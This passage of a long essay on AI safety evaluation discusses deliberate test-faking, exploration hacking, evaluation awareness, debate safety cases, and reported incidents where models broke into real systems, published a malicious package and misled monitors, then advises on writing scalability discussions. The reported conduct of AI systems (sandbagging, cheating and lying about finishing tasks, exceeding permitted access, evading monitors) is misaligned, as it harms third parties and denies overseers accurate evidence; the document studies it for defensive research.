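Safe tests also become scarcer as systems improve. A very persuasive system, for example, might be dangerous in any long conversation, including one with its testers.

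However, researchers can study an AI system far more thoroughly than an employer can study an employee. They can run the same agent through an enormous number of situations, change one detail at a time and repeat the tests after each round of training. Carlsmith thinks such experiments could be extremely powerful, but their value depends on whether the system is trying to hide something. If it isn't, its behaviour may still change when the danger is real, but the change isn't meant to escape detection, and researchers can look for similar changes in safe settings. He therefore treats ruling out deliberate faking as a separate step that developers need to complete before relying on good behaviour in tests.

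### Whether small steps help

One reply is that developers don't have to go from simple tasks to critical ones in a single step. Google DeepMind's 2025 paper *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* assumes "approximate continuity", meaning that general capabilities don't jump suddenly as inputs such as computing power and research effort gradually increase. If so, developers can find a safety method's flaws on a system only slightly weaker than the next one. But capabilities that grow smoothly with inputs can still grow quickly over time. If AI speeds up AI research, developers may go through many steps in a few months, with little time to learn from each.

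Extrapolating from earlier models also requires dangerous behaviour to change gradually, and it doesn't always. In 2026, Anthropic gave eight models a simulated cybersecurity exercise that they could solve only by leaving the permitted area. Claude Opus 4.7 took a severely harmful action, such as breaking into a third party's system, in 22% of runs, Opus 4.8 in 39% and Mythos 5 in 82%. Extending the trend from the earlier models would not have predicted 82%. The newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took such actions in 31% and 33% of runs.

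An automated auditor was trying to provoke harm in these runs, so the rates are probably higher than in a fixed exercise, and Anthropic is wary of drawing an exact ranking from them. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists a limitation of the company's own safety arguments: relevant capabilities and propensities might change suddenly with scale.

The history of Mythos 5 also partly supports the reply, because the model did real but limited harm, its developer studied what had gone wrong, and the next models behaved better. Small steps work well for faults such as recklessness, which appear while people can still recover from them, but badly for a system that would misbehave only once it could succeed. That system would behave well at every earlier step and build up a clean record. People who disagree about small steps often disagree about how likely such a system is.

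### Splitting critical work into low-stakes parts

Another reply is that people can organise the work so that no single attempt is critical. In 2021, Christiano defined a low-stakes setting as one in which a small number of decisions can do only a little damage. Let *ρ* be the most damage one decision can do and *k* the number of decisions the system makes before developers retrain it. The setting is low-stakes if *ρk* is small compared with everything at stake. For example, if a decision can lose at most £1,000 and developers retrain the system after every 100 decisions, it can lose at most £100,000 before they correct it.

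With a perfect training objective, the total loss over *T* decisions, compared with an aligned system, grows no faster than *ρk*√*T*. A hundred times as many decisions would then cost at most about ten times as much, because the system keeps learning from its mistakes. If training still leaves errors in a share *ε′* of cases, the bound has a second term:

loss ≤ constant × (*ρk*√*T* + *ρε′T*).

The second term grows in proportion to the number of decisions. Retraining doesn't reduce it, because it comes from mistakes that the training signal misses.

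*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to an agent that does AI research inside a company. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. In the sketch, the agent works for perhaps 12 hours in a datacentre with no outside connection, does what would take a person one or two weeks, and sends back a research paper. Staff then reset the datacentre. The developers train the agent through debate and keep training it while it is in use. The danger is that the agent sabotages the research, for example by faking results.

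The argument has four main claims:

| Claim | Support | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Training has taught the agent to play the debate game nearly as well as possible | Its reward has stopped rising, and it isn't holding back good arguments | Nobody yet has a reliable way to show that it isn't holding back |
| An agent that plays this well is wrong in only a small share of cases | A proof about the game, and evidence that the human judges are reliable | Judges may share a bias, or an argument may hide a flaw that neither side can find |
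| The error rate stays low during use | Training continues on the agent's real work | People must be able to tolerate mistakes until training corrects them |
| Errors at this rate can't cause an unacceptable outcome | Effective sabotage takes many bad actions | The claim fails if one bad action is enough |

An agent can limit its own training by holding back, because training reinforces only what the agent tries. If it never used a certain strong argument, training could not reinforce that argument, and the agent's reward would level off as though it had nothing left to learn. Buhl and colleagues call this exploration hacking and describe the lack of a remedy as a major gap.

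The claim about correct answers assumes that a short debate gives the same result as one that follows every argument and every reply, which would be impossibly long. A real debate follows a single path, but strong debaters choose it by anticipating the others, much as one game of Go between strong players shows which of them is better without covering every possible move. This assumption fails if a debater can win with a flawed argument that is too complicated for anyone to find the mistake.

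The last claim depends heavily on the stakes. Suppose a run contains 10,000 actions and the error rate is 1 in 1,000, or about ten errors per run. If sabotage takes 30 bad actions and errors are independent, the chance that a run contains at least that many errors is about 1 in 4 million. If sabotage takes only one bad action, almost every run contains an opportunity for it.

Errors may not be independent, though. An agent that behaved perfectly in 999 runs and badly throughout the next would have the same average error rate of 1 in 1,000. Resetting the datacentre makes it harder for the agent to coordinate across runs, and continued training should catch some bad actions within a run. But Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that an agent might interfere with the resets and copies of the same system might coordinate without exchanging messages.

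In a high-stakes setting, the last two claims fail. One error may cause an unacceptable outcome, so developers can't wait for the agent to make mistakes in use and then train them away. Buhl and colleagues suggest two ways to extend the argument. One is to have the agent propose many actions and use debate to assess them before it takes any, so that training could correct bad proposals instead of bad actions. They think this might repair the claim about the error rate during use, but would only partly repair the claim about the consequences of errors.

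Buhl and colleagues also hope to reuse the evidence for the first two claims. They want methods for finding situations in which a model would answer differently, so that they can detect exploration hacking. The same methods might help developers build tests that resemble real use more closely. The errors people overlook may also be mostly minor, in which case the errors that survive debate would do little harm. This needs separate evidence, because people also miss many critical errors, as Casper and colleagues noted. Buhl and colleagues are far from confident in these extensions, and don't think current techniques can support a strong argument even in the low-stakes case.

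Splitting a critical task into harmless parts is still useful when people can check the work before it is used, as when a company holds back a research paper for review. A grid operator, however, must sometimes act within seconds, and one action may be irreversible. Splitting also works only if the parts stay harmless when combined.

### When AI does the alignment research

AI safety research is a hard case for that assumption, because a developer may release a dangerous system based on a flawed paper. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that this could happen even if the AI agents doing the research never try to sabotage it. Three of its four authors also worked on the debate safety case.

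In one possible plan, each generation of agents helps people assess the next. They produce an overall safety assessment, which is an estimate of the probability that the next system is not scheming, or secretly pursuing a goal of its own. If that probability is high enough, the developer releases the new system and uses it to help assess its successor. A convincing but mistaken assessment could therefore lead the developer to rely on an untrustworthy system for evidence about the next one.

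Such assessments have to rely on proxies, because researchers can't safely give the new system a chance to do serious harm and see what it does. They can measure its honesty on test questions, examine its internal activity, or study small models that they have deliberately made to misbehave. Someone then has to judge how far these results apply to the real system, without known correct answers to check that judgement against.

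Even if every paper describes its own experiment accurately, an assessment that combines their results can be badly wrong if it treats them as independent when they share an assumption. Suppose ten papers each report a result that is three times as likely if a system isn't scheming as if it is, and the starting probability of scheming is 50%. If the results are independent, the probability falls to 1 in (3¹⁰ + 1), or about 1 in 59,000. But if all ten papers rely on the same theory of how models behave, and there is still a 10% chance that the theory is wrong and the results provide no evidence about scheming, the probability is about 0.10 × 0.50, or 5%, which is nearly 3,000 times higher.

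Bowkis and colleagues call such work "hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks", which lack clear criteria for success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. Scientists have often been wrong about such questions. Nineteenth-century physicists, for example, widely accepted that light travelled through an invisible medium, the aether, and abandoned the idea only after experiments and a better theory. The delay was tolerable in physics, but if developers learn that a safety assessment was wrong from the behaviour of a system they have already released, the correction may come too late.

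Human researchers make these mistakes too, but Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons why errors in AI research may be harder to find:

- Training rewards work that people approve of, so the remaining errors tend to be ones that people miss.
- Some mistakes are unlike human ones. An agent might put the word "scheming" in the file name of a scheming test, and so reveal the test to the model.
- Agents with the same weights and training data tend to make the same errors.
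- Agents produce more research than people can review carefully.
- Some of their arguments may use concepts that people can't follow.

Current models misreport their work. Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' own tests on impossible coding tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 lied about finishing in 29% of samples. But the testers knew the tasks were impossible, so the cheating and lying were easy to catch. The figures don't measure how many subtle errors reviewers miss. The first reason is best supported by experiments such as Wang's, in which training against a judge made the judge accept many more wrong answers. Bowkis and colleagues offer plausible mechanisms for the claim that AI research will mislead people more than human research does, but no direct comparison.

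The available remedies have the same problem, because someone still has to judge the result. Developers could train agents to predict the outcomes of existing honesty tests and hope that the agents also learn to design good ones. But developers cannot confirm that the agents have learned this if nobody can tell whether a new test is good. Developers could also split an assessment into smaller questions, as debate does. Some of those questions would still require difficult judgement, and Bowkis and colleagues say that existing methods have no satisfactory way to recombine answers whose errors are correlated.

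They do propose some useful rehearsals. Researchers could give an agent the notes from a project completed after the agent's training cutoff and compare its conclusions with the known result. They could also have one team hide errors in a collection of papers and another team look for them with AI help. Or agents could condense a large body of research into a few new experiments, which would be scored by how well another agent can predict the original findings from them. People could then check a few results instead of thousands. These rehearsals would test research judgement better than another coding benchmark would, though only on questions that somebody has already answered.

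### Models that suspect a test

Any of these rehearsals is less informative if the model recognises it and behaves differently as a result. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. The technical report behind that post, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), finds that many of the properties that let a monitor catch a misbehaving agent are weakening, some faster than the institute expected.

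If a model suspects a test in 96% of trials, a clean record could be much weaker evidence of safety. In the worst case, the model always behaves well when it suspects a test and never suspects one during real use. Of 3,000 clean trials, only the 120 in which it suspected nothing would then be evidence about real use. The upper bound on its failure rate would rise from 0.1% to about 2.5%, or 25,000 failures in a million actions.

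A model can suspect a test without changing what it does, so the actual loss of information may be much smaller. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Anthropic's readings of Mythos 5.2's internal activity linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice in 43% of audit transcripts, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1. The post reasonably criticises Anthropic for giving little or no estimate of how the model's behaviour changed, or even in which direction.

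A small experiment in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) measured the change more directly. It gave two Claude models a task that tempts them to cheat, with and without a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The line cut cheating from 34% to 7% in Fable 5.2, but only from 57% to 53% in its predecessor, Fable 5.1. The experiment covered one task and took a few days, and peralice calls the result very tentative. If the result holds up, an unchanged test that worked on one model may be misleading on the next.

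Researchers can measure this effect by running the same task with and without signs of a test and reporting both results. This is harder when a model suspects a test in every version, because they then have no unsuspecting run for comparison.

### Cybersecurity tests that reached real systems

A model that thinks its environment isn't real may also behave worse. Anthropic's September 2026 assessment covers four incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems during cybersecurity exercises, after being told they had no internet access. Mythos 5 also published a malicious software package, which 15 outside systems installed, and repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that it was in a simulation.

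In July, Anthropic had largely accepted the model's statements that nothing was real and described the incidents as closer to operational failures, but further experiments changed its view. When researchers showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 the same evidence without the earlier history, the copies were much more likely to recognise a real system. When they replayed the incident with clearer signs that the internet was real, the model acknowledged more possible harm but mostly carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that the model's reasoning was biased towards conclusions that let it continue the task. An evaluator therefore can't dismiss harmful behaviour in a test just because the model wrote that nothing was real.

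Claude Opus 4.7 failed for a different reason. It recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise, because the company's name was nearly the same as the fictional target's. In replays, Opus 4.7 acted against the company's system about 69% of the time. Adding evidence that the company was real barely changed the rate, which was then 67%. A notice on the company's system saying that access was not permitted reduced the rate to 23%, and a stronger note in the instructions reduced it to zero. A test that varied only how real the target looked would have missed what changed this model's behaviour.

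Anthropic's pre-release tests missed these problems because none included both mixed signs about whether the situation was real and an exercise with no permitted solution. The incidents were also too rare for ordinary sampling to find reliably. The company searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents, involving six runs in total. At that average rate of roughly one run in 23,500, a random sample of 3,000 transcripts would include none of these runs about 88% of the time.

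But the rate differs greatly between situations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) covers a separate exercise in which the UK institute deliberately allowed internet access and Mythos 5 ran without its usual cyber safeguards. The model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs, or 21%. For a developer who knows that such a situation is coming, the 21% is far more relevant than the average of 1 in 23,500, but it is difficult to know which situations are coming.

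The UK institute's researchers later recreated that exercise as a simulation. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) found that the model often attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. This strongly supports Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young's doubts about judging agents by questionnaire. The researchers saw similar results in models from other developers. They recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when the model says it is in a simulation.

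Simulated replications have their own limit, since a model can correctly recognize that they are simulations. In Anthropic's version, the model had described the situation as fake in some way in every run with severe harm. The newer models did less harm partly because they reached that conclusion less often. This is encouraging, but it doesn't show what they would do if they were certain that the people were real, and researchers can't create that certainty without deceiving the model or endangering someone.

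Developers therefore add other safeguards, such as monitors, in case the model misbehaves. If a model does something dangerous in 1 run in 1,000 and a monitor misses 1 dangerous run in 100, only 1 run in 100,000 gets through, provided the two failures are independent. The failures were not independent in the Mythos 5 incident. One of Anthropic's offline monitors, tested on the transcript, flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, because the model's claims about a simulation misled the monitor as well. With the reasoning removed, the monitor flagged about 50%. Anthropic's newer blocking monitors, built to detect escapes from a restricted environment, reliably caught the behaviour, but the company built them after seeing failures of this kind.

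Anthropic believes that none of its four incidents would have happened if the test environments had been cut off from the internet as intended. Engineers can check such a barrier as often as they like before the model starts, without endangering anyone. But the barrier protects people only while the model can't get around it, and it doesn't help with a task such as running a power grid, where the system must be connected to work.

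## Write the scalability discussion, and review one

A paper's scalability discussion explains how far its result should hold beyond the tested setting, and why. Saunders and colleagues wrote one in 2017, when they estimated the human labour their Atari technique would need on harder games and concluded that it would not scale. A reviewer of that year's AI safety research, writing for donors, was more impressed by this conclusion than by the technique, and remarked that researchers don't often publish negative results. The reviewer took "would not scale" to mean "would not work", which is too strong, because the technique did work in Pong and Space Invaders. The most useful part of the conclusion was the estimate of how much labour a harder game would need.

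### What conferences ask for

NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, rejects papers without review if they lack its checklist. Authors answer each question with yes, no or not applicable, and can add a sentence or two of justification. One question is whether the claims in the abstract and introduction match the results, including how far readers can expect the results to generalise. For the question on limitations, authors should point out strong assumptions, consider how they might fail in practice, and reflect on the scope of their claims if they used only a few datasets or runs.

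Good answers to these two questions would contain much of a scalability discussion. But neither question mentions more capable systems, higher stakes or human labour, and NeurIPS encourages a separate limitations section without requiring one. A paper on the Atari technique could truthfully report that it covered only three games and answer "yes" to both questions without estimating what a fourth game would require. ACL Rolling Review, in its *Responsible NLP Research checklist* for language research, similarly expects papers to discuss their limitations.

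Authors may fear that reviewers will use an admitted weakness against them. NeurIPS says in its checklist that reviewers will be told not to penalise honesty about limitations, and it advises reviewers to reward authors for being open.

The NeurIPS (2026) reviewing guidelines also have a separate category for negative results, with a high standard. The result must rest on deeper analysis than a failed experiment, change how researchers approach an important question, and contradict a popular belief. The Atari forecast would probably fail the last test, since few readers would be surprised that watching an agent takes time. Forecasts like this fit better in an ordinary paper about the technique, which is where Saunders and colleagues put theirs.

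*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that only 72 (34%) came with a statement of which risks they did not cover. Good scalability discussions are probably rarer still, because a forecast is harder to write than a list of untested risks.

### The X-Risk Sheet

A more demanding form already exists. Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, proposed the X-Risk Sheet, a set of 15 questions that authors answer about how their paper affects existential risk, meaning the risk of permanently curtailing humanity's long-term potential. About half of the questions concern whether the work also makes AI systems more capable. Three tick-box questions come closest to scalability, and a tick is a warning sign:

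| Question | Reason for asking |
|---|---|
| Result fragility: do the findings rest on strong theoretical assumptions, depend heavily on exact settings, or lack a test on leading tasks or models? | Plausible ideas are plentiful in deep learning, so an untested one has relatively low expected value |
| Human unreliability: does the approach depend strongly on hand-built features, expert supervision or human reliability? | General methods tend to overtake hand-built ones, and a system that depends on reliable people is unreliable |
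| Competitive pressures: does the approach trade off strongly against intelligence, other capabilities or economic value? | Developers may not use it unless regulations require it |

Hendrycks and Mazeika filled in a sheet for *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, a well-known paper on adversarial training. This method trains an image classifier on images altered slightly in the ways most likely to fool it. They ticked competitive pressures because adversarial training costs more and makes classifiers less accurate on ordinary images. They add that, for these reasons, most image classifiers in real use aren't trained this way, but that cheaper versions might eventually make it worthwhile where safety is critical.

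The most far-sighted remark in that sheet is in a free-text answer, and naming an assumption there was more useful than ticking a box. The method protects against changes below a certain size, and Hendrycks and Mazeika concede that this way of measuring size may not be relevant to the problem they care about most, in which a powerful system exploits flaws in its objective. Rando and colleagues later made a similar point about attacks on language models.

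The boxes can miss the human labour a technique needs before it operates. In another example, which covers 25 text adventure games where people had labelled actions as moral or immoral, Hendrycks and Mazeika left the box for human unreliability empty. They explain that the methods don't depend on human reliability during operation, although they do depend on labels from people. By the same reasoning, the Atari paper could leave the box empty, since the Blocker replaces the person once it has learned enough. Yet the technique would not scale because of the human labour needed before that point. A question asking for the number of hours of that labour would have revealed the problem.

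### Six things to write down

Authors don't need a 15-question form to tell readers how far a result should hold. A paragraph is usually enough if it does six things:

1. Name the intended use. "High-stakes settings" is too vague to check, whereas "a coding agent with access to a company's live servers" tells readers what the technique would face.
2. State the conditions that the result relied on, including any dependence on the system being weak, and point out which ones the intended use would remove.
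3. Give the cost formula or the trend, with its units and the range of values measured.
4. Report the hardest setting tried, even if the technique failed there.
5. Say where failure should appear first.
6. Say what result would change the forecast.

The fifth item takes the most thought, because authors have to rank the conditions. The invented model that checks plans would probably fail first when developers start rewarding plans for passing the check, and only later because the agent has become more capable than the checker. Developers who know this can avoid using the checker as a reward.

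The last item makes the forecast testable. In the guidance for their sheet, Hendrycks and Mazeika likewise suggest that authors say what would change their minds. "More research" isn't an answer, because it doesn't specify which experiment to run.

Authors can often supply all six from experiments they have already done. For the 2017 work on learning from human preferences, the intended use might have been tasks where people can recognise the desired behaviour but can't specify it. The method relied on clips that a person could judge quickly, and each comparison took three to five seconds of labour. In the hardest game, Qbert, the agent never beat the first level. The robot hand that only appeared to grasp an object showed that the method could be expected to fail on work whose faults the evaluators couldn't see. Evidence that people could reliably find errors in work they couldn't do themselves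 would have improved the forecast.

That discussion would have anticipated one of the main problems RLHF later had. It would also have been badly wrong about labour if the authors had assumed that comparisons would stay as quick, because comparing two summaries later took far longer than comparing two clips. If the discussion had included the seconds per comparison, readers could at least have seen which number to update.

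### A model discussion and a weak one

A scalability discussion for the Atari paper might look like this:

> The method is for agents that must learn without a single unacceptable action. It works only if a person can recognise every such action in time to stop it, and if the dangers appear while that person is still watching. Labelling time is seconds per observation × observations per catastrophe × catastrophes needed. That came to 4.4 hours for a new Pong agent, but would be about 110 days for one that had already learned caution. In Road Runner, the hardest game, the agent still died about once in 10,000 frames, and an early Blocker failed only after 16 million frames. Labelling time should be the first limit to scaling, on tasks where catastrophes are rare or appear late. A classifier that learned equally well from a tenth as many catastrophes would cut the 110 days to 11. No experiment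 here involved an agent that hides what it is doing.

This takes about 150 words. A weak discussion of the same experiments might be:

> Human intervention made learning much safer in Atari games, reducing catastrophes by up to 100%. Because the trained Blocker removes the need for continuous human oversight, the approach is a promising step towards safe learning in real-world domains such as self-driving cars. Like any learned component, the Blocker can make mistakes. Future work will use more data-efficient classifiers to scale the method to more complex environments.

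An author could defend every sentence of the weak version. Its faults are in what it leaves out:

| Weak wording | What it hides |
|---|---|
| "by up to 100%" | In Road Runner, the agent still died about a hundred times in every million frames |
| "removes the need for continuous human oversight" | The person could stop after a few hours only because a careless agent had quickly supplied 120 catastrophes |
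| "can make mistakes" | One Blocker worked well for most of a run and then let deaths rise almost to the level of an agent with no oversight |
| "Future work will scale the method" | Which quantity has to fall, and by how much |

The mention of self-driving cars is the most harmful part, because it suggests a use without discussion of whether the conditions would hold there. A person overseeing an already fairly careful car would wait a very long time for each attempted catastrophe, and couldn't slow the traffic to step in, the way the researchers slowed the games.

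The model version is also easier to correct than the weak version because it includes numbers that readers can recalculate. For example, a reader who knows that Blockers can now follow written rules can see that this removes most of the 110 days of labelling for training, and can then ask how much labour the testing will take.

### Reviewing a scalability discussion

A reviewer can check a good deal of a scalability discussion without repeating any experiments:

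- Compare the abstract with the hardest setting tried. If the technique failed there, the abstract shouldn't give only the best result.
- Ask what "scale" refers to: work that is harder to judge, more capable systems, more varied situations or costlier errors.
- Turn any clean record into an upper bound. No failures in 200 independent runs still allows a failure rate of about 1.5%.
- Look for the number of hours people spent, and what would make that number grow.
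- Redo the arithmetic.
- Imagine the paragraph in another paper. If it would fit there unchanged, it contains no forecast about this technique.

The arithmetic is worth the trouble because even careful researchers make mistakes in it. The 125-hour estimate in the 2018 version of the Atari paper is one likely example, and Yu and colleagues provide a more recent one. They sensibly recommend that researchers avoid calling a failure rate on test prompts a "probability" of harm, because test prompts don't reflect how often people make each kind of request. Instead, researchers can multiply the failure rate by how common such requests are:

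estimated frequency = (1 − refusal rate) × share of real queries.

Yu and colleagues apply this to Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model. It refused 95.1% of test requests for hateful or toxic content, and such requests made up 0.14% of real queries, which gives about 7 harmful answers in 100,000 queries. But two of their four results don't follow from the formula:

| Category | Refusal rate | Share of real queries | Published result | Result from the formula |
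|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violence and extremism | 80.6% | 0.79% | 1.15% | 0.15% |
| Sexual content | 84.8% | 5.93% | 0.12% | 0.90% |

Violence is the most frequent problem in the published figures, but applying the formula puts sexual content first. A reviewer could also have noticed, without calculating anything, that the published figure for violence is larger than the share of queries about violence, which is impossible if the model refuses any of them.

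One common fault to look for is the promise that "future work will scale this", which treats an unsolved problem as a matter of time. Saunders and colleagues also ended with future work, but most of their suggestions addressed a specific factor in the human labor required, such as the number of catastrophes a Blocker needs to learn from. Authors can fix the vague promise by saying what has to improve and by how much.

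Another fault is drawing a trend from two points. Suppose a technique blocks 90% of attacks on a small model and 92% on a model ten times as large, with 200 attacks on each. A straight line through these points predicts 94% after the next tenfold increase. But with samples this small, the true change between the two models could be anything from a fall of about 4 percentage points to a rise of about 8. Even perfect measurements at two sizes couldn't show whether the trend is straight. In Anthropic's cybersecurity exercise, the rate of severe harm jumped with Mythos 5 and then fell with newer models, so a line drawn through the jump would have wrongly predicted a further rise.

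It is harder to notice when a paper omits how much human labour its technique needs, because nothing on the page looks wrong. A paper may describe its labels as "expert-verified" without reporting how many experts checked them, how long they took, or how many labels the researchers threw away. Reviewers can often estimate the labour from the method description. If they can't, they should ask for a figure, since a technique that needs an hour of expert time per decision is of little use for an agent that makes thousands of decisions a day.

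### How well experts and models judge proposals

These checks catch errors and omissions, but a reviewer still has to decide whether a forecast is plausible, and experts often disagree about such questions. For *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 write 135 proposals for AI safety research, three for each of 45 questions. Ten researchers with six months to four years of AI safety experience scored the proposals from 1 to 5. For each question, four of them scored the three proposals alone, then discussed them in pairs and revised their scores.

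Before the discussions, researchers agreed on which of two proposals was better 53% of the time, barely more than chance. Discussion alone did not help, as researchers agreed with those in the other pair 49% of the time afterwards. Agreement reached 68% only when a researcher was strongly confident in their preference after discussion, which was the case in 65 of 353 comparisons.

Baig and colleagues then built a benchmark from the clearest cases, 92 pairs in which a confident researcher had scored one proposal at least two points above the other. They estimate that even on these pairs, other researchers would agree with the benchmark's answers only 77% of the time.

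A scalability paragraph that gives conditions, costs and the expected first failure should help with three causes of disagreement between researchers. In recorded conversations, the most common cause, at 23%, was different expectations about facts, such as how well a technique would generalise. Another 17% of disagreements arose because one researcher had misread the proposal, and 9% because one didn't know about earlier work. The paragraph would help less with the 21% that came from weighing importance, novelty and tractability differently.

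AI models did worse than the experts. The best of them, Claude Fable 5, chose the same proposal as the benchmark 60% of the time, with a margin of error of about ten points, and the others were statistically indistinguishable from chance. Fable 5 scored 48% at low reasoning effort and improved with more reasoning. Models paid too much attention to how well a proposal answered the question it was written for, despite instructions not to. When Baig and colleagues removed the question, accuracy rose by 17 points on the 18 pairs that shared one. Being good at other work did not guarantee good judgement. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were among the leading models on general tests of agents but scored near chance.

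*TASTE* may underestimate what a careful reviewer can do. One commenter objected that neither the people nor the models had enough resources to form a considered opinion. The researchers had 90 minutes alone and 60 minutes in discussion for every 15 proposals, or ten minutes per proposal. Reviewers of a finished paper usually spend longer and have results to examine. But even at this pace, four researchers spent two and a half hours on each of nine batches, a total of 90 hours, or about an hour of expert time for each of the 92 pairs that survived the selection. If AI agents produce safety research in large quantities, judging all of it this way will take a lot of expert time.

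Models do far better when an experiment can settle who is right. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) gave models and human experts eight open-ended problems in AI research. The model being tested designed experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate coding agent carried them out. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, used computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best expert attempts (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37) and cost about a thirtieth as much per run. The two benchmarks measure different skills and rank different models first, so they don't conflict. Together they suggest that a reviewer should use a model to design and run a test of a scalability forecast rather than ask it whether the forecast sounds right.

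### Whether venues should require it

If experts disagree this much, requiring every author to forecast could produce many confident guesses. The X-Risk Sheet illustrates the danger. On it, authors describe a future scenario in which their research could prevent the sudden, large-scale loss of life. In the answer for adversarial training, Hendrycks and Mazeika move from image classifiers to an AI system that has significant power over people and exploits flaws in its objective, although the paper's experiments involved nothing like this.

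However, authors already make such claims voluntarily in their introductions. It would be better to ask them where they expect the technique to fail first, since they gain little by exaggerating the answer. NeurIPS also lets authors mention ambitious goals as motivation if they make clear that the paper doesn't achieve them. A requirement to discuss scalability should likewise accept "unknown beyond one model size" as an answer, because it is informative and often true.

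The risk of discarding good ideas too early is more serious. Christiano expected debate to start working with much smaller models than it did, and an honest forecast based on those smaller models might have persuaded reviewers to reject the idea. Instructions not to penalise honesty help only if reviewers follow them. NeurIPS offers some protection through its "Concept & Feasibility" category for highly original ideas too broad to validate in one paper, but authors must still support their claims strongly.

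The Atari paper suggests that a discouraging forecast can also lead to further work on a technique. Saunders and colleagues explained why their technique required too many resources and how others might reduce that requirement, and Prakash and colleagues tried one of those remedies two years later. Reviewers should therefore judge whether a forecast is well supported, not whether it is favourable. A paper that identifies why a promising technique comes to require too many resources may be more useful than one that reports a slightly better score.

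Authors are likely to respond to any mandate with boilerplate. The weak discussion of the Atari paper would satisfy a rule that demanded only a paragraph on scalability. A rule could instead ask for the hours of human labour, the hardest setting tried and the first failure they expect, which authors can't copy from another paper. Some would still answer carelessly, but reviewers can challenge a wrong number much more easily than a vague sentence.

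Hendrycks and Mazeika argue that it is simplistic to require all safety work to reduce a risk directly, because failures in complex systems usually have many interacting causes. Better monitoring tools, cheaper safety features and a stronger safety culture can all make accidents less likely without fixing any particular fault. Requiring each paper to explain how it would directly prevent a disaster would undervalue this work.

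A scalability discussion only has to cover whether the benefit will last as conditions change, so it doesn't need such a story. Suppose a tool that warns operators about unusual behaviour raises one false alarm per 1,000 actions. At 10,000 actions a day, operators can investigate all ten false alarms, but at a million actions a day they get a thousand and will probably start ignoring them. The author can report this limit without naming a disaster that the tool would prevent. For a new benchmark, the author can discuss whether its scores will still separate safe systems from unsafe ones once models can recognise the test.

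These answers support a limited requirement. Authors who suggest using their safety technique beyond the setting they tested should have to say what would change, what resources it would take and where they expect the technique to fail. Authors who claim nothing beyond their own experiments should need only one sentence to say so.
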